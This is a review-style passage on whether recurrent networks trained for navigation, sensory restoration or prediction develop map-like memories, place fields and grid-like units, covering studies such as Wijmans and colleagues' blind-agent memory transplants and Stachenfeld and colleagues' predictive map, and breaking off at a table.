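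Bakermans and colleagues supplied these distance and direction codes, so the network did not have to learn them. They propose that an agent in a new room could start such a code when it first meets a wall, then update it from its own movements. This code would drift too, and the agent would need further contact with walls to correct it.

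## Maps in the memory of agents trained to reach goals

Kanitscheider and Fiete's network learned to report a position, but animals usually move to reach something. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map would also form in an agent trained only to reach goals. They trained an LSTM agent to find its way to a given point in an unfamiliar house. The "blind" agent also lacks hearing and touch, and senses only its own movement.

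### The task and the reward

The houses are virtual copies of real ones. The agent starts at a random place and receives the goal as coordinates relative to the start, for example 5 m north and 2 m west. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The network has three LSTM layers of 512 units and carries $3 \times 512 \times 2 = 3{,}072$ numbers from one step to the next. Its inputs include the goal, the agent's last action, and the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start. There is no noise, so the agent never has to correct drift. The agent doesn't know where the walls are, but tracking its position is easier than in Kanitscheider and Fiete's task, where position was the main unknown.

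The agent learns by reinforcement learning, from rewards rather than correct answers. At each step the reward is the reduction in distance to the goal minus a small time penalty, and stopping at the goal earns a bonus. The simulator uses the true floor plan to compute this distance as the length of the shortest walkable path. If the agent heads straight for the goal but into a dead end, the distance can grow, making the reward negative. The floor plan therefore influences training, although the agent never sees it and gets no rewards during tests. Training took about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, and the tests covered 1,008 journeys in 18 others.

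### Reaching the goal without sight

The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of the test journeys. To measure how direct its routes were, Wijmans and colleagues gave each journey $i$ an efficiency score

$$E_i = S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $l_i$ is the length of the path taken. If the shortest path is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m, the score is 0.625. The average was 62.9%, or about 66% for successful journeys alone.

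| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind LSTM agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Clairvoyant wall-follower | 100% | 46% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-follower is a version of the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right. The clairvoyant version always gets the better direction from an oracle, but its paths were much less efficient than the LSTM agent's. The agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces in view, had trained on a larger collection of houses.

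The LSTM agent also spends most of its time near walls, but it must be doing more than the Bug algorithm. It could be using general knowledge of how houses are laid out, or remembering this particular house. To test how much it relies on memory, Wijmans and colleagues reset the LSTM's state to zero and fed it only the last $k$ observations before each action. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 m on average.

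The agent had not trained with a shortened memory, so 1,000 steps is only a rough guide to how much it needs. Agents trained with a fixed memory length did better than the original agent did when its memory was cut to the same length. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, they did not match the original agent with its full memory. This suggests that some useful information is older than 256 steps, although the different training method may also have held these agents back.

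Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single house, separately for each of three houses, with coordinates fixed to the house instead of to the starting point. These agents behaved very differently. They took nearly the shortest paths, did not follow walls, and succeeded 100% of the time in their own house and 0% in others. Their weights could store the routes, much as the weights of Kanitscheider and Fiete's single-room network could store the walls. The experiment changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, so it does not separate their effects.

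### Detecting walls without touch

Kanitscheider and Fiete's network received a signal whenever the rat touched a wall. The blind agent has to infer collisions from its change in position. If it tries to move forward and moves less than 25 cm, it has probably hit something. A linear classifier predicted from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on new data, or 96% when using only 10 of the 3,072 memory values.

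Wijmans and colleagues compare these results with the 50% expected from random guessing. If most steps are free of collisions, always answering "no collision" would score above 50%, so the share of collision-free steps would be a better baseline. The ten values also separate turns from successful forward moves. They respond to what has just happened and need not be tied to any place, so they are not place-like units.

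### The memory transplant

A signal for the latest collision is not a map. To find out whether the memory also describes the house, Wijmans and colleagues transferred it from one agent to another:

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a target T in an unfamiliar house.
2. A second agent begins at S with the first agent's final hidden state and memory cells as its own.
3. The second agent travels to T.

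The second agent has the same architecture and senses as the first, but it learned its own weights while starting from transplanted memories. Neither agent trained in the test houses, so any information the second one has about the layout at the start must come from the transplant.

The second agent reached an efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It even scored slightly higher than the agent with a depth camera, which had to find its way on a first visit.

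The difference of 22 points overstates the value of the memory. The second agent makes a journey only if the first one completed it, which removes the 5% of journeys where the first agent failed. Two controls give a fairer comparison. In one, the second agent starts with a memory of all zeros. In the other, it receives the memory of an untrained LSTM, with random weights, that was moved along the first agent's path. This tests whether an LSTM would retain a useful record of the journey even without training.

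The untrained memory was no better than the empty one. The trained memory outperformed both by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success. Transplanting the trained memory therefore helps considerably, and the first agent must have learned during training how to store the useful information.

The transplant helped equally on the reverse journey, from T to S. This is good evidence that the memory is not a list of actions, which would be hard to use in reverse because every turn would have to change direction. The memory could still be a list of visited coordinates, which would work both ways because the second agent always receives its exact position.

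### Shortcuts and the trail explanation

The second agent would have to do more than retrace a trail to become more efficient. In a sample of 216 journeys, 62% contained at least one excursion, a part of the path that roughly forms a loop. Excursions were 8.2 m long on average. To test whether the second agent skips them, Wijmans and colleagues measured how far the points of one path $A$ are from another path $B$:

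$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\min_{b \in B}\, d(a,b)$$

where $d$ is the walking distance. Suppose the first agent goes down a hallway, explores a side room and comes back, while the second walks straight down the hallway. The points in the side room are far from the second path, so $D(\text{first},\text{second})$ is large. Every point on the second path is also on the first, so $D(\text{second},\text{first})$ is zero. The difference between the two measures how much of the excursion the second agent has removed. It was 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.21 with the empty one and 0.23 with the untrained one.

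The second agent also crossed some ground that the first had not. On journeys where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the reverse journey. Wijmans and colleagues interpret this as the agent inferring that unvisited space is free of obstacles, for example when it cuts diagonally across a room instead of following two of its sides.

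These distances are only one or two forward steps. An agent that remembered a trail without the loops could achieve them by cutting corners, using some general knowledge of where houses have open floor. O'Keefe and Nadel's cognitive map has to support much more, including travel between any two places by any open path. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not meet this definition. They use "map" for any spatial representation that enables intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts. A harder test would be to send the second agent to a place that was neither the start nor the target of the first journey.

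In a further experiment, the second agent no longer received its position and had to rely on the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It could still often complete journeys of up to about 5 m, although it needed extra rewards during training.

### Decoding floor plans

If the memory contains a map, a decoder should be able to reconstruct it. Wijmans and colleagues trained a multilayer decoder to convert the first agent's final memory into a floor plan, a 96 by 96 grid of cells marked as free or blocked. They scored the floor plan only within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited, in houses that neither the agent nor the decoder had trained on.

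The score is the overlap between the predicted and true plans, called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}$$

The average overlap between the true and predicted free areas was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network's. If each area covered 100 cells, an overlap of 32.5% would mean that they shared about 49 of the 151 cells they covered together ($49/151 \approx 0.325$). At 12.5%, they would share about 22 cells.

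The plans are therefore rough, but they include places the agent never visited. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Unless the agent had bumped into the second wall, it had no evidence that the wall was there, so the decoder's drawing of it was probably based on what houses usually look like. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs knowledge of typical houses as well as the agent's memory.

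The decoder is itself a powerful network, so it could also do some of the mapping, perhaps by extracting a remembered path and drawing a typical house around it. Training the same decoder on a plain list of the agent's positions and collisions would show how much better, if at all, the LSTM's memory is than the record it was built from. The untrained LSTM is a weaker control because it may have lost most of that record.

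### Detours fade from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder that received the memory from a different journey. The decoders were less accurate for positions on excursions. Another decoder marked all the places the agent had visited, with lower confidence along the excursions than along the rest of the path.

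The agent thus appears to forget detours, which partly explains the shortcuts after a transplant. If a side room has mostly disappeared from the memory, the second agent can skip it without comparing routes on a map. Information about the detour could remain in a form that the decoder fails to read, but the second agent's behaviour suggests that it has little influence.

This selectivity makes sense given the reward. The agent has one goal per journey and its memory is reset to zero afterwards, so remembering a side room that does not lead to the goal is of little further use. It would be useful if the agent later had to find something there. The networks of Lambrechts and Bolland were similarly selective.

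### Why sighted agents may not need a map

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera and the same kind of movement sensor, with conflicting results. The untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than the trained agent's on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but lower on the average of the accuracies for free and blocked cells (53.1% against 61.8%, where guessing gives 50%). The researchers could not use the transplant test because sighted agents already take nearly optimal paths, which leaves no room for improvement.

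They conjecture that a network learns to build maps only if the task has no easier solution. To avoid a wall it has already hit, a blind agent has to remember it, whereas a sighted agent can see it. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a graph of connected places, and fill in the details from what it sees. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could miss such a graph.

Some other results fit this conjecture. The LSTM agent with rich visual input in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, whose units lacked compact fields, appeared to rely on something like visual search. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono and colleagues (2024) removed the easy solution. During training, a sighted agent repeatedly passes its recurrent memory to blind helpers, which must use it to reach nearby goals. If the memory lacks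 information about the obstacles, the helpers fail, and training changes what the sighted agent stores. The resulting memory represented where an agent can go more accurately than it represented the exact appearance of the surroundings, and it improved navigation by a real robot in an office building. The helpers also provide a much richer training signal, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the harder problem alone.

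### Later evidence from sighted agents and robots

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found that sighted agents trained to reach points or objects encode which nearby locations are reachable and how far they have come from the start. Masking certain individual units greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, extended this work to a physical robot, which they observed over 262 journeys. The robot's memory is a GRU, a gated recurrent network somewhat simpler than an LSTM. They decoded a local map of free and blocked space from it, on a scale of about 3 m. They also found fairly precise plans for the near future, but no evidence of correct long-term plans. Similarly, a decoder could predict the blind agent's position ten steps ahead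 better than chance, but not much further ahead, because the agent does not foresee its own dead ends.

This result only partly changes the conclusion about sighted agents. It shows that a network with vision can still store the layout of its surroundings, but a map of the next few metres covers much less than the plan of a house.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), an LSTM steers a simulated uncrewed aircraft among other aircraft. An agent without memory levelled off at a success rate of about 10% with three other aircraft, while the LSTM agent progressed to ten aircraft. Linear decoders could read the aircraft's own position and its distance to the nearest other aircraft from the LSTM's memory. The decoding scores were 0.72 to 0.84 for values from 10 steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for values from 30 steps earlier.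 An aircraft is usually still close to where it was 10 steps ago, so part of the accuracy at 10 steps may not require memory. The record also fades within dozens of steps, which makes it more like a trace of recent events than a lasting map.

The limitation may also lie in the network's design. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) trained several recurrent networks, including an LSTM and a GRU, to remember landmarks seen during a random walk. Each landmark had a label and a position relative to the robot. At the end of the walk, the networks had to output each landmark's label and its position as seen from the robot's final location. They recalled every label correctly, but their position errors were large, especially for landmarks seen early in the walk.

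A remembered position relative to the robot has to change whenever the robot moves. If a landmark is $a$ metres ahead and $r$ metres to the right, and the robot turns left by an angle $\theta$, the new values are

$$r' = r\cos\theta + a\sin\theta, \qquad a' = a\cos\theta - r\sin\theta.$$

A landmark 3 m ahead is 3 m to the right after a left turn of 90 degrees. The update multiplies stored values by quantities that depend on the latest movement. An LSTM mostly adds its input to its previous activity when it computes a new candidate value, and its forget gate can only scale each memory value by a factor between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues therefore added a multiplication by a function of the input:

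$$g_t = \tanh\big((W_s x_t + b_s) \odot (W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\big)$$

This greatly reduced the position errors, and it improved long-range navigation by 23.5% compared with standard recurrent networks.

The blind agent avoids this difficulty because it receives its position relative to a fixed starting point. It can store a collision at those coordinates and leave the stored value unchanged as it moves. A depth image shows walls relative to the camera, so a sighted agent first has to convert their positions to fixed coordinates. This extra step may also explain the unclear floor plans, besides the availability of easier solutions. The depth-camera results were mixed, so they do not establish Yang and colleagues' stronger claim that the map result does not extend to visual input.

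Some engineers instead build the map into the agent's memory. The walking robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) has a memory laid out as a grid, and at each step it reads and updates only the part of the grid around its estimated position. Such a robot can explore well, but we can't infer from this whether an ordinary recurrent network would develop a map.

### Changing the memory directly

The transplant replaces the whole memory, so it cannot show which part matters. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened more selectively. Their agent, a GRU with 128 units, sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it in a ten-by-ten maze. It makes repeated trips to the same goal and keeps its hidden state between them. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final trips were close to the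 shortest possible.

Jin and Jia identified the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. They then recorded hidden states from the best runs and inserted them into the agent. With these states, the agent usually settled on a successful route after about 50 steps, compared with 250 normally. The speed-up remained when they randomised all the other directions, but disappeared when they randomised the path-related ones.

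This is direct evidence that the agent uses that part of its hidden state. But the inserted states came from runs along good paths, and the directions were selected because they matched the shape of a path, so the agent may have received a good route and little information about the rest of the maze.

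## Which training tasks produce place fields

Kanitscheider and Fiete trained their LSTM to report a position, so it is not very surprising that some of its units respond to position. Place-like units also appear in networks whose training target doesn't include position. Some of these networks learn to restore damaged sensory input, others to predict the next input or to store experiences compactly. Comparing them helps identify which conditions place fields depend on and how much can be inferred from a place field about what a network learned to do.

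### Restoring incomplete sensations

*Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2024) simulated an agent that wanders through a 1 m × 1 m room. The agent receives many sensory signals. Each varies smoothly across the floor in its own random pattern, so nearby places produce similar sensations and distant places usually do not.

At every step, the network receives the current signals with noise added and up to 20% of them hidden, and has to output the complete, noise-free values. Researchers call a network that learns to reproduce its own input an autoencoder. This one has 1,000 recurrent units whose activity is essentially never negative, and it receives neither the agent's position nor its movements. Training minimises

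$$L = \overline{(\hat e - e)^2} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar r_n^{\,2}$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the restored sensations $\hat e$ and the true ones $e$. The second is a penalty on activity, where $\bar r_n$ is the average activity of unit $n$, $N$ is the number of units and $\lambda$ is 200. A unit that is active everywhere has a high average, which increases the penalty.

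After training, about 10% of the units were active. About 80% of those scored above 5 on spatial information, compared with an average of 0.29 for the sensory signals. These scores are not on the same scale as those of Skaggs and colleagues. If the agent visits the whole floor evenly, the usual formula cannot give more than 4 bits for a 1 m room with the paper's 30 cm bins. The paper weights each bin by the probability that the unit fires there rather than by the time the agent spends there, which may explain the higher values. The contrast between units and inputs is still large, and many of the units' maps show compact fields.

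### How a threshold cuts out a field

At each place in the room, the network receives a list of sensory values, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per value. These values change smoothly across the room, so neighbouring places give neighbouring points, and the whole floor forms a curved surface in this space. A unit without recurrent input is active only where a weighted sum of the values exceeds a threshold, which sets a flat boundary through the space. If the boundary cuts off one bulge of the surface, the unit is active in one patch of the floor.

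For example, suppose a rat walks along a track and senses two signals, $(\cos a, \sin a)$, where $a$ rises from 0 degrees at one end to 180 at the other. The pairs trace a semicircle. A unit that fires when $\sin a$ exceeds 0.8 is active from about 53 to 127 degrees, so it has a single field in the middle of the track. A unit driven by $\cos a$ is most active at the start, and its activity falls steadily along the track.

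Wang and colleagues argue that training favours units of the first type because a unit whose activity rises steadily across the room would dominate the restored sensations in too many places. The example suggests that this is not the whole reason, because the output layer sums weighted activities, so a few units that copied $\cos a$ and $\sin a$ would restore both signals exactly without narrow fields.

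The penalty on activity probably favors place-like units. A unit that copies $\sin a$ has an average activity of 0.64 over the track. The unit with the threshold, scaled so that its peak is also 1, averages 0.27. Because the penalty squares these averages, it is less than a fifth as large for the second unit as for the first. When Wang and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, all the active units became place-like.

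Fields also appeared only when there were more than 100 sensory signals. Having many signals makes it easier for a unit to fire in only one place. Suppose a unit's weights match the sensations at one spot, and each signal varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With $D$ signals, the weighted sum is about $D$ at that spot and typically about $\sqrt{D}$ in size, positive or negative, at distant ones. With 4 signals, these values are 4 and 2, so a unit with a threshold halfway to the peak would fire in about 16% of distant places. With 100 signals, they are 100 and 10, so a unit with a threshold of 50 would fire almost only at the matching spot and its surroundings.

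The same calculation shows how much the inputs contribute. With so many signals, each location has its own combination of sensations, so the current input almost determines the agent's position. Kanitscheider and Fiete's LSTM, by contrast, had to work out its position from memory. The autoencoder's fields are very sharp, but they are not evidence that it could do the same.

In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) later trained nine networks that differed only in the maximum share of missing input they had to restore, from 10% to 90%. Removing more input produced more place-like units and made position easier to decode from them, but the networks recalled the sensations less well. This supports the idea that filling in missing information encourages place fields. However, the training also supplied spatial information, because it pushed some units towards the activity of simulated grid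 cells.

### Remapping that needs further training

To test for remapping, the 2024 study trained the autoencoder in one room, then in a second, then in the first again, and recorded its activity after each session. Of the place-like units, 39 were active only in the first room, 94 only in the second and 130 in both. The fields in the two rooms had little in common, but most of the first room's fields returned to their original places when the agent went back there.

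The weights changed throughout this test. Wang and colleagues measured the change in a set of weights $W$ as

$$s = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If every weight grew by 10%, $s$ would be 0.1.

| Move | Change in recurrent weights | Change in input weights |
|---|---|---|
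| Room 1 to room 2 | 0.564 | 0.169 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0.430 | 0.141 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the recurrent connections drive the remapping by silencing units that are useful in one room but not in the other. The input weights change little, so each unit's boundary stays roughly where it was, and its old field can return. This is plausible, but the size of a weight change does not establish its effect on remapping. Freezing each set of weights in turn would be a better test.

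Kanitscheider and Fiete's networks remapped with all their weights fixed, which is a much stronger result for a single return visit than the autoencoder's. The autoencoder came closer to this with experience. Wang and colleagues trained it for 10 minutes in each of 20 rooms and repeated the cycle 30 times. When the agent re-entered a room in the third cycle, the correlation between the network's activity and its earlier activity in that room was at first only 0.35. In the last cycle, it was 0.92 from the start. By then the network presumably needed little or no new learning to switch between rooms. The place fields still drifted slowly over the cycles, as they do in animals.

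### Predicting the next view in a maze

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig trained a 380-unit LSTM to predict the next sensation, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the present one. Their agent runs through a T-shaped maze with return paths from both arms to the start. It sees the colour of the wall in each of four directions, and halfway up the stem it hears a tone that indicates a left or right turn. The network receives no information about position or movement. After training, most of its units had well-separated place fields, which together covered the maze.

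Place fields in such a maze are easier to explain than those in an open room. The agent follows one of two fixed loops and always reaches a given place after the same number of steps, so a unit that responded only to the number of steps since the start would also have a place field.

However, the fields Jude and Hennig found appeared without any penalty on activity, and in LSTM units, which can have negative activity. A limit on activity is therefore not always necessary. They counted any area with more than 30% of a unit's peak activity as its field, and measured activity on one run in each direction. The agent also moved along a line, where a field can be compact in only one dimension. It is unclear whether the same training would give an LSTM compact fields across an open floor.

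Jude and Hennig stopped the agent at the top of the stem, where it has to turn, while the network kept receiving the view from that point. A decoder trained to predict the agent's next location placed it further and further along the arm that the tone had indicated, until the decoded position was back at the start. Jude and Hennig then trained the network to choose the rewarded arm as well as to predict colours. After this training, the decoded position moved into the indicated arm, jumped to the other arm and later returned to the first. Johnson and Redish had found similar sweeps in the hippocampus of rats that paused at a choice point.

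The decoded position may run ahead of the agent without any planning. The agent was always moving during the first stage of training, so the network's activity may just continue through a sequence it has learned. The alternation between arms is harder to explain this way, but it does not seem necessary for making the right choice. A network that learned from rewards alone had no sweeps and also reached perfect performance, though it needed more than twice as many runs through the maze.

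### Place-like and grid-like units from one objective

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) combined the two tasks. Its network receives noisy, partly hidden sensations from an arena 2.2 m wide and has to predict the complete sensations at the next step. Half of the network's 2,048 units receive the sensations, along with the agent's speed and change of heading. The other half receive input only from other units.

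Wang and colleagues added two constraints. Following Dale's law, a rule of thumb about real neurons, each unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits all of them. They also fixed the biases, the constant offsets in the units' inputs, at zero. A unit with a negative bias could stay inactive without inhibition from other units.

They counted a spatially tuned unit as place-like if it had fewer than three fields and at least 35% of its activity was in the largest one. Grid-like units needed at least four fields and a grid score above 0.3. The score is

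$$G = \min(\rho_{60}, \rho_{120}) - \max(\rho_{30}, \rho_{90}, \rho_{150})$$

To compute the grid score, one first correlates a unit's map with shifted copies of itself, which gives a pattern with peaks at the shifts where the map matches itself. $\rho_\theta$ is the correlation between this pattern and a copy of it rotated by $\theta$ degrees. A triangular lattice matches itself after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees but not 30, 90 or 150, so its score is high.

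The main network had 307 place-like and 58 grid-like units. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, the number of place-like units hardly varied, with a mean of 299.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9. The number of grid-like units averaged 30.0, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The grid-like count also depended heavily on the definition, rising from 58 to 542 in the main network when the required grid score was lowered to 0.1.

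Wang and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks with different combinations of noise, masking and activity decay rate. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common with more noise and did not appear with heavy masking, even under the looser definition. Each combination had only one run, and the highest noise level was 0.45, compared with 0.8 in the main network. The sweep is therefore good evidence that place-like units are robust, but weaker evidence about the conditions that gave the main network its grid-like units.

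Changing the design had the following effects:

- Without the sign constraint on the weights, the number of grid-like units among those without direct input fell from 58 to 3. Most of the remaining cells had stripes or irregular groups of fields.
- With trainable biases, no unit met the criteria for a grid-like unit, but place-like units still appeared.
- Without any movement input, both types still appeared, presumably because successive sensations already reveal how the agent is moving.

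Chance may account for part of the falls from 58 to 3 and to zero, because the average over ten runs was only 30, and a count of 3 is just 1.4 standard deviations below it. Running each altered network several times would show how much of the fall is due to chance. The loss of the lattice pattern makes it less likely that chance is the only cause. Researchers also disagree about how much the grid-like units in networks trained on path integration result from the design rather than the task.

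Wang and colleagues attribute the place-like units to the need to correct damaged sensations, which requires the network to find the place that best matches each one. To predict the next sensation, the network must also move from one place to another, and they suggest that grid-like units support this step. Heavier masking made more place-like units appear among the units without direct input, which fits their explanation of place-like units. Their explanation of grid-like units is less secure, because showing that the network uses these units for prediction would require intervening on them. Place-like units appeared before grid-like units during training, just as place cells develop before grid cells in young rats.

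### Place fields as a result of memory compression

*Place cells may simply be memory cells* (Benna and Fusi, 2021) proposes that a brain might have an autoencoder of this kind to store similar experiences efficiently. In their view, the hippocampus is mainly a memory device, and place fields result from this efficient storage.

Suppose a rat visits the same corner ten times, and each experience has 1,000 features, 50 of which differ from the usual pattern. Storing every experience in full takes 10,000 values. Storing the usual pattern once and then only the differences takes 1,500, plus a record of which features differ. The differences are also easier to store because they involve fewer active units, and the number of random patterns a memory network can hold grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of units active in each.

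To test the idea, Benna and Fusi simulated an animal that crosses a square arena in straight lines from wall to wall. The input to their network is a random mixture of the animal's heading, its distance from the last wall and its starting position along that wall. These quantities determine the animal's current position, so the current input again contains that information. The network learns to reproduce the input from a layer with few active units and no recurrent connections.

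Some units in this layer developed a single place field, while others had several fields or responded along the boundaries. The fields were much noisier when the weights were random instead of learned. For such mixed inputs, place-cell-like fields required both learning and a penalty that kept activity sparse. This also answers a possible objection to the threshold explanation, that any random threshold unit would have an equally good field.

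The weights in this model never stop changing, so the fields depend on recent experience. The animal favoured one corner in some sessions and the opposite corner in others. A classifier could use activity in the current session to identify which corner the animal had favoured in the previous one. Its accuracy was barely above chance with a single snapshot of activity, but high when many snapshots were combined. Benna and Fusi therefore predict that some apparently random variation in place cells carries information about the recent past.

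A second prediction is that place fields change with how compressible the surroundings are. In the abstract for his seminar *Are place cells just memory cells?*, Fusi describes a test in which he and his collaborators recorded thousands of hippocampal neurons at once in mice exploring virtual environments. Varying the compressibility of the sensory information changed the properties of place cells in line with the theory. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strongly the result supports the theory.

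### Place fields as predictions

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, start from future reward instead of memory. On their account, a place cell's activity represents how often the animal can expect to visit the cell's place in the future, with early visits counting more than late ones. If the animal is now at $s$, the activity of the cell for place $s'$ is proportional to

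$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(s_t = s')\;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the animal is at $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later visits lose weight. Researchers call $M$ the successor representation.

Suppose a rat always runs along a track from place 1 to place 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The cell for place 5 has an activity of 1 at place 5, 0.5 at place 4 and 0.25 at place 3. It is silent at place 6 because the rat will not come back. The field therefore extends against the direction of travel. If the rat always ran the other way, the field would extend towards place 10. In an open room where the animal wanders at random, being in one place predicts visits to nearby places in all directions, and the field looks like an ordinary round place field.

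Such a code makes it easy to compute the value of a place, the total discounted reward that the animal can expect from there:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

If the only reward is 8 at place 5, place 3 has a value of $0.25 \times 8 = 2$. If the reward moves, the animal can immediately compute new values from the same $M$. But $M$ depends on the animal's habits, so it becomes outdated if a new reward leads the animal to take different routes.

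The sensory-prediction networks are trained to predict the sensation one step ahead, not a discounted count of future visits. In Jude and Hennig's work, the decoded position ran ahead of the agent only when the agent stood still. This differs from a place field that extends backwards while the animal is running.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The two accounts overlap because both allow place fields to change with experience. If an animal starts to favour one corner, compression changes because some sensations become more common, and the predictive map changes because the animal takes different paths. Decoding an earlier preference from present activity would count against a fixed map of space, but it would not show which account is right. The accounts differ more clearly when an experiment changes either the sensations or the movements and leaves the other alone:

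| Change | Memory compression | Predictive map |
|---|---|---|
| The animal always runs one way along a track | No backward skew from compression alone | Fields extend backwards |
| An undetectable barrier blocks a familiar route | Little direct change, because sensations are the same | Fields near the barrier change and stop at it |
| The scenery becomes more compressible, but the paths stay the same | Place-cell properties, such as field size, change | No change |

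The first two entries for memory compression follow from the model's reliance on sensory input. They hold only approximately, because a barrier also changes where the animal goes and therefore what it usually senses. The last entry for the predictive map assumes that the animal can still recognise each place.

Some existing data favour the predictive map. Stachenfeld and colleagues cite recordings in which place fields skewed backwards as rats ran repeatedly along a track. In a maze where a barrier forced a detour, fields near the barrier changed more than those further away. The barrier result is weaker evidence than the skew, because an ordinary barrier also looks and feels different from open floor.

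The predictive map only partly matches the observed effect of reward on place fields. Under this model, fields should be larger near a reward, because an animal that lingers there can expect to still be there at the next step. In rats that swam around a ring-shaped maze to a hidden platform, more fields were centred near the platform, as the model suggests, but they were about the same size as fields elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their account of reward is incomplete.

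The 2026 network of Wang and colleagues also predicts that place fields keep their centres when walls are added or removed. The centres stayed in place when the agent moved from an open arena to a maze of ten parallel corridors in the same space, and when the wall between two separate rooms it had explored was removed. Part of this stability comes from the simulation, which kept the sensations at each location similar except near the walls. Stable centres would not rule out a predictive map either, because a predictive field is usually still strongest at the place the cell represents. The shapes of the fields would be more informative, especially if the corridor walls barely changed the animal's sensations.

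Experiments with real walls can provide some of the data. Lee et al. (2024) recorded large groups of neurons in CA1, another subfield of the hippocampus, while mice explored a familiar square arena. They divided the floor into a three-by-three grid and walled off different sections to vary the arena's shape. Virtual reality could separate the causes further, because an experimenter can block a path there without displaying a wall. It could also test the 2024 autoencoder's most distinctive prediction, that place fields will become unstable if the scenery keeps changing rapidly while the layout stays the same. A predictive map could stay stable through such changes as long as the animal still knew where it was.

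Both accounts could also be right, but about different stages. The predictive map describes how often each place leads to the others, which requires that the animal can already tell places apart. Compressing sensations could provide that ability, since it produces similar activity on repeated visits to the same place. The animal's habitual routes could then reshape the resulting fields. In that case, fields in a new environment should be roughly symmetrical at first and develop a backward skew only with repeated travel in one direction.

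## The dispute over grid cells in trained networks

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 network, the number of grid-like units varied widely between training runs, while the number of place-like units hardly changed. Researchers had already been arguing about grid-like units for years. Several groups reported that these units emerge when a network learns path integration. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (a co-author of the LSTM study) responded that the units came from modelling choices other than the path-integration task.

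### What the networks received and had to output

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a simple recurrent network with 100 units. The network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and was trained to output the animal's two coordinates, so the training target contained nothing like a place cell or a grid cell. Training penalised high activity and large input and output weights, and each unit received random noise.

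Some trained units were active at regularly spaced spots. In a square arena the spots formed a rectangular lattice, whereas real grid cells usually form a triangular lattice even in a square arena. In triangular and hexagonal arenas the lattices were closer to triangular. Other units responded along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular fields.

Banino, Barry and colleagues published a second network the same year, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. It was an LSTM followed by a linear layer, and it was trained to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells from velocity. Grid-like units appeared in the linear layer, a random half of which was silenced by dropout during training. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, found it striking that the model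 "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

To find out why the two networks had different lattices, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, trained three kinds of network on the same simulated place cells. One was a copy of Banino and colleagues' LSTM, one was a simple recurrent network, and one was a single layer that received place-cell activity and did no path integration at all. The lattice depended on the shape of the place fields and on whether the units could have negative activity, and hardly on the kind of network:

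| Network | Training target | Units that appeared in a square arena |
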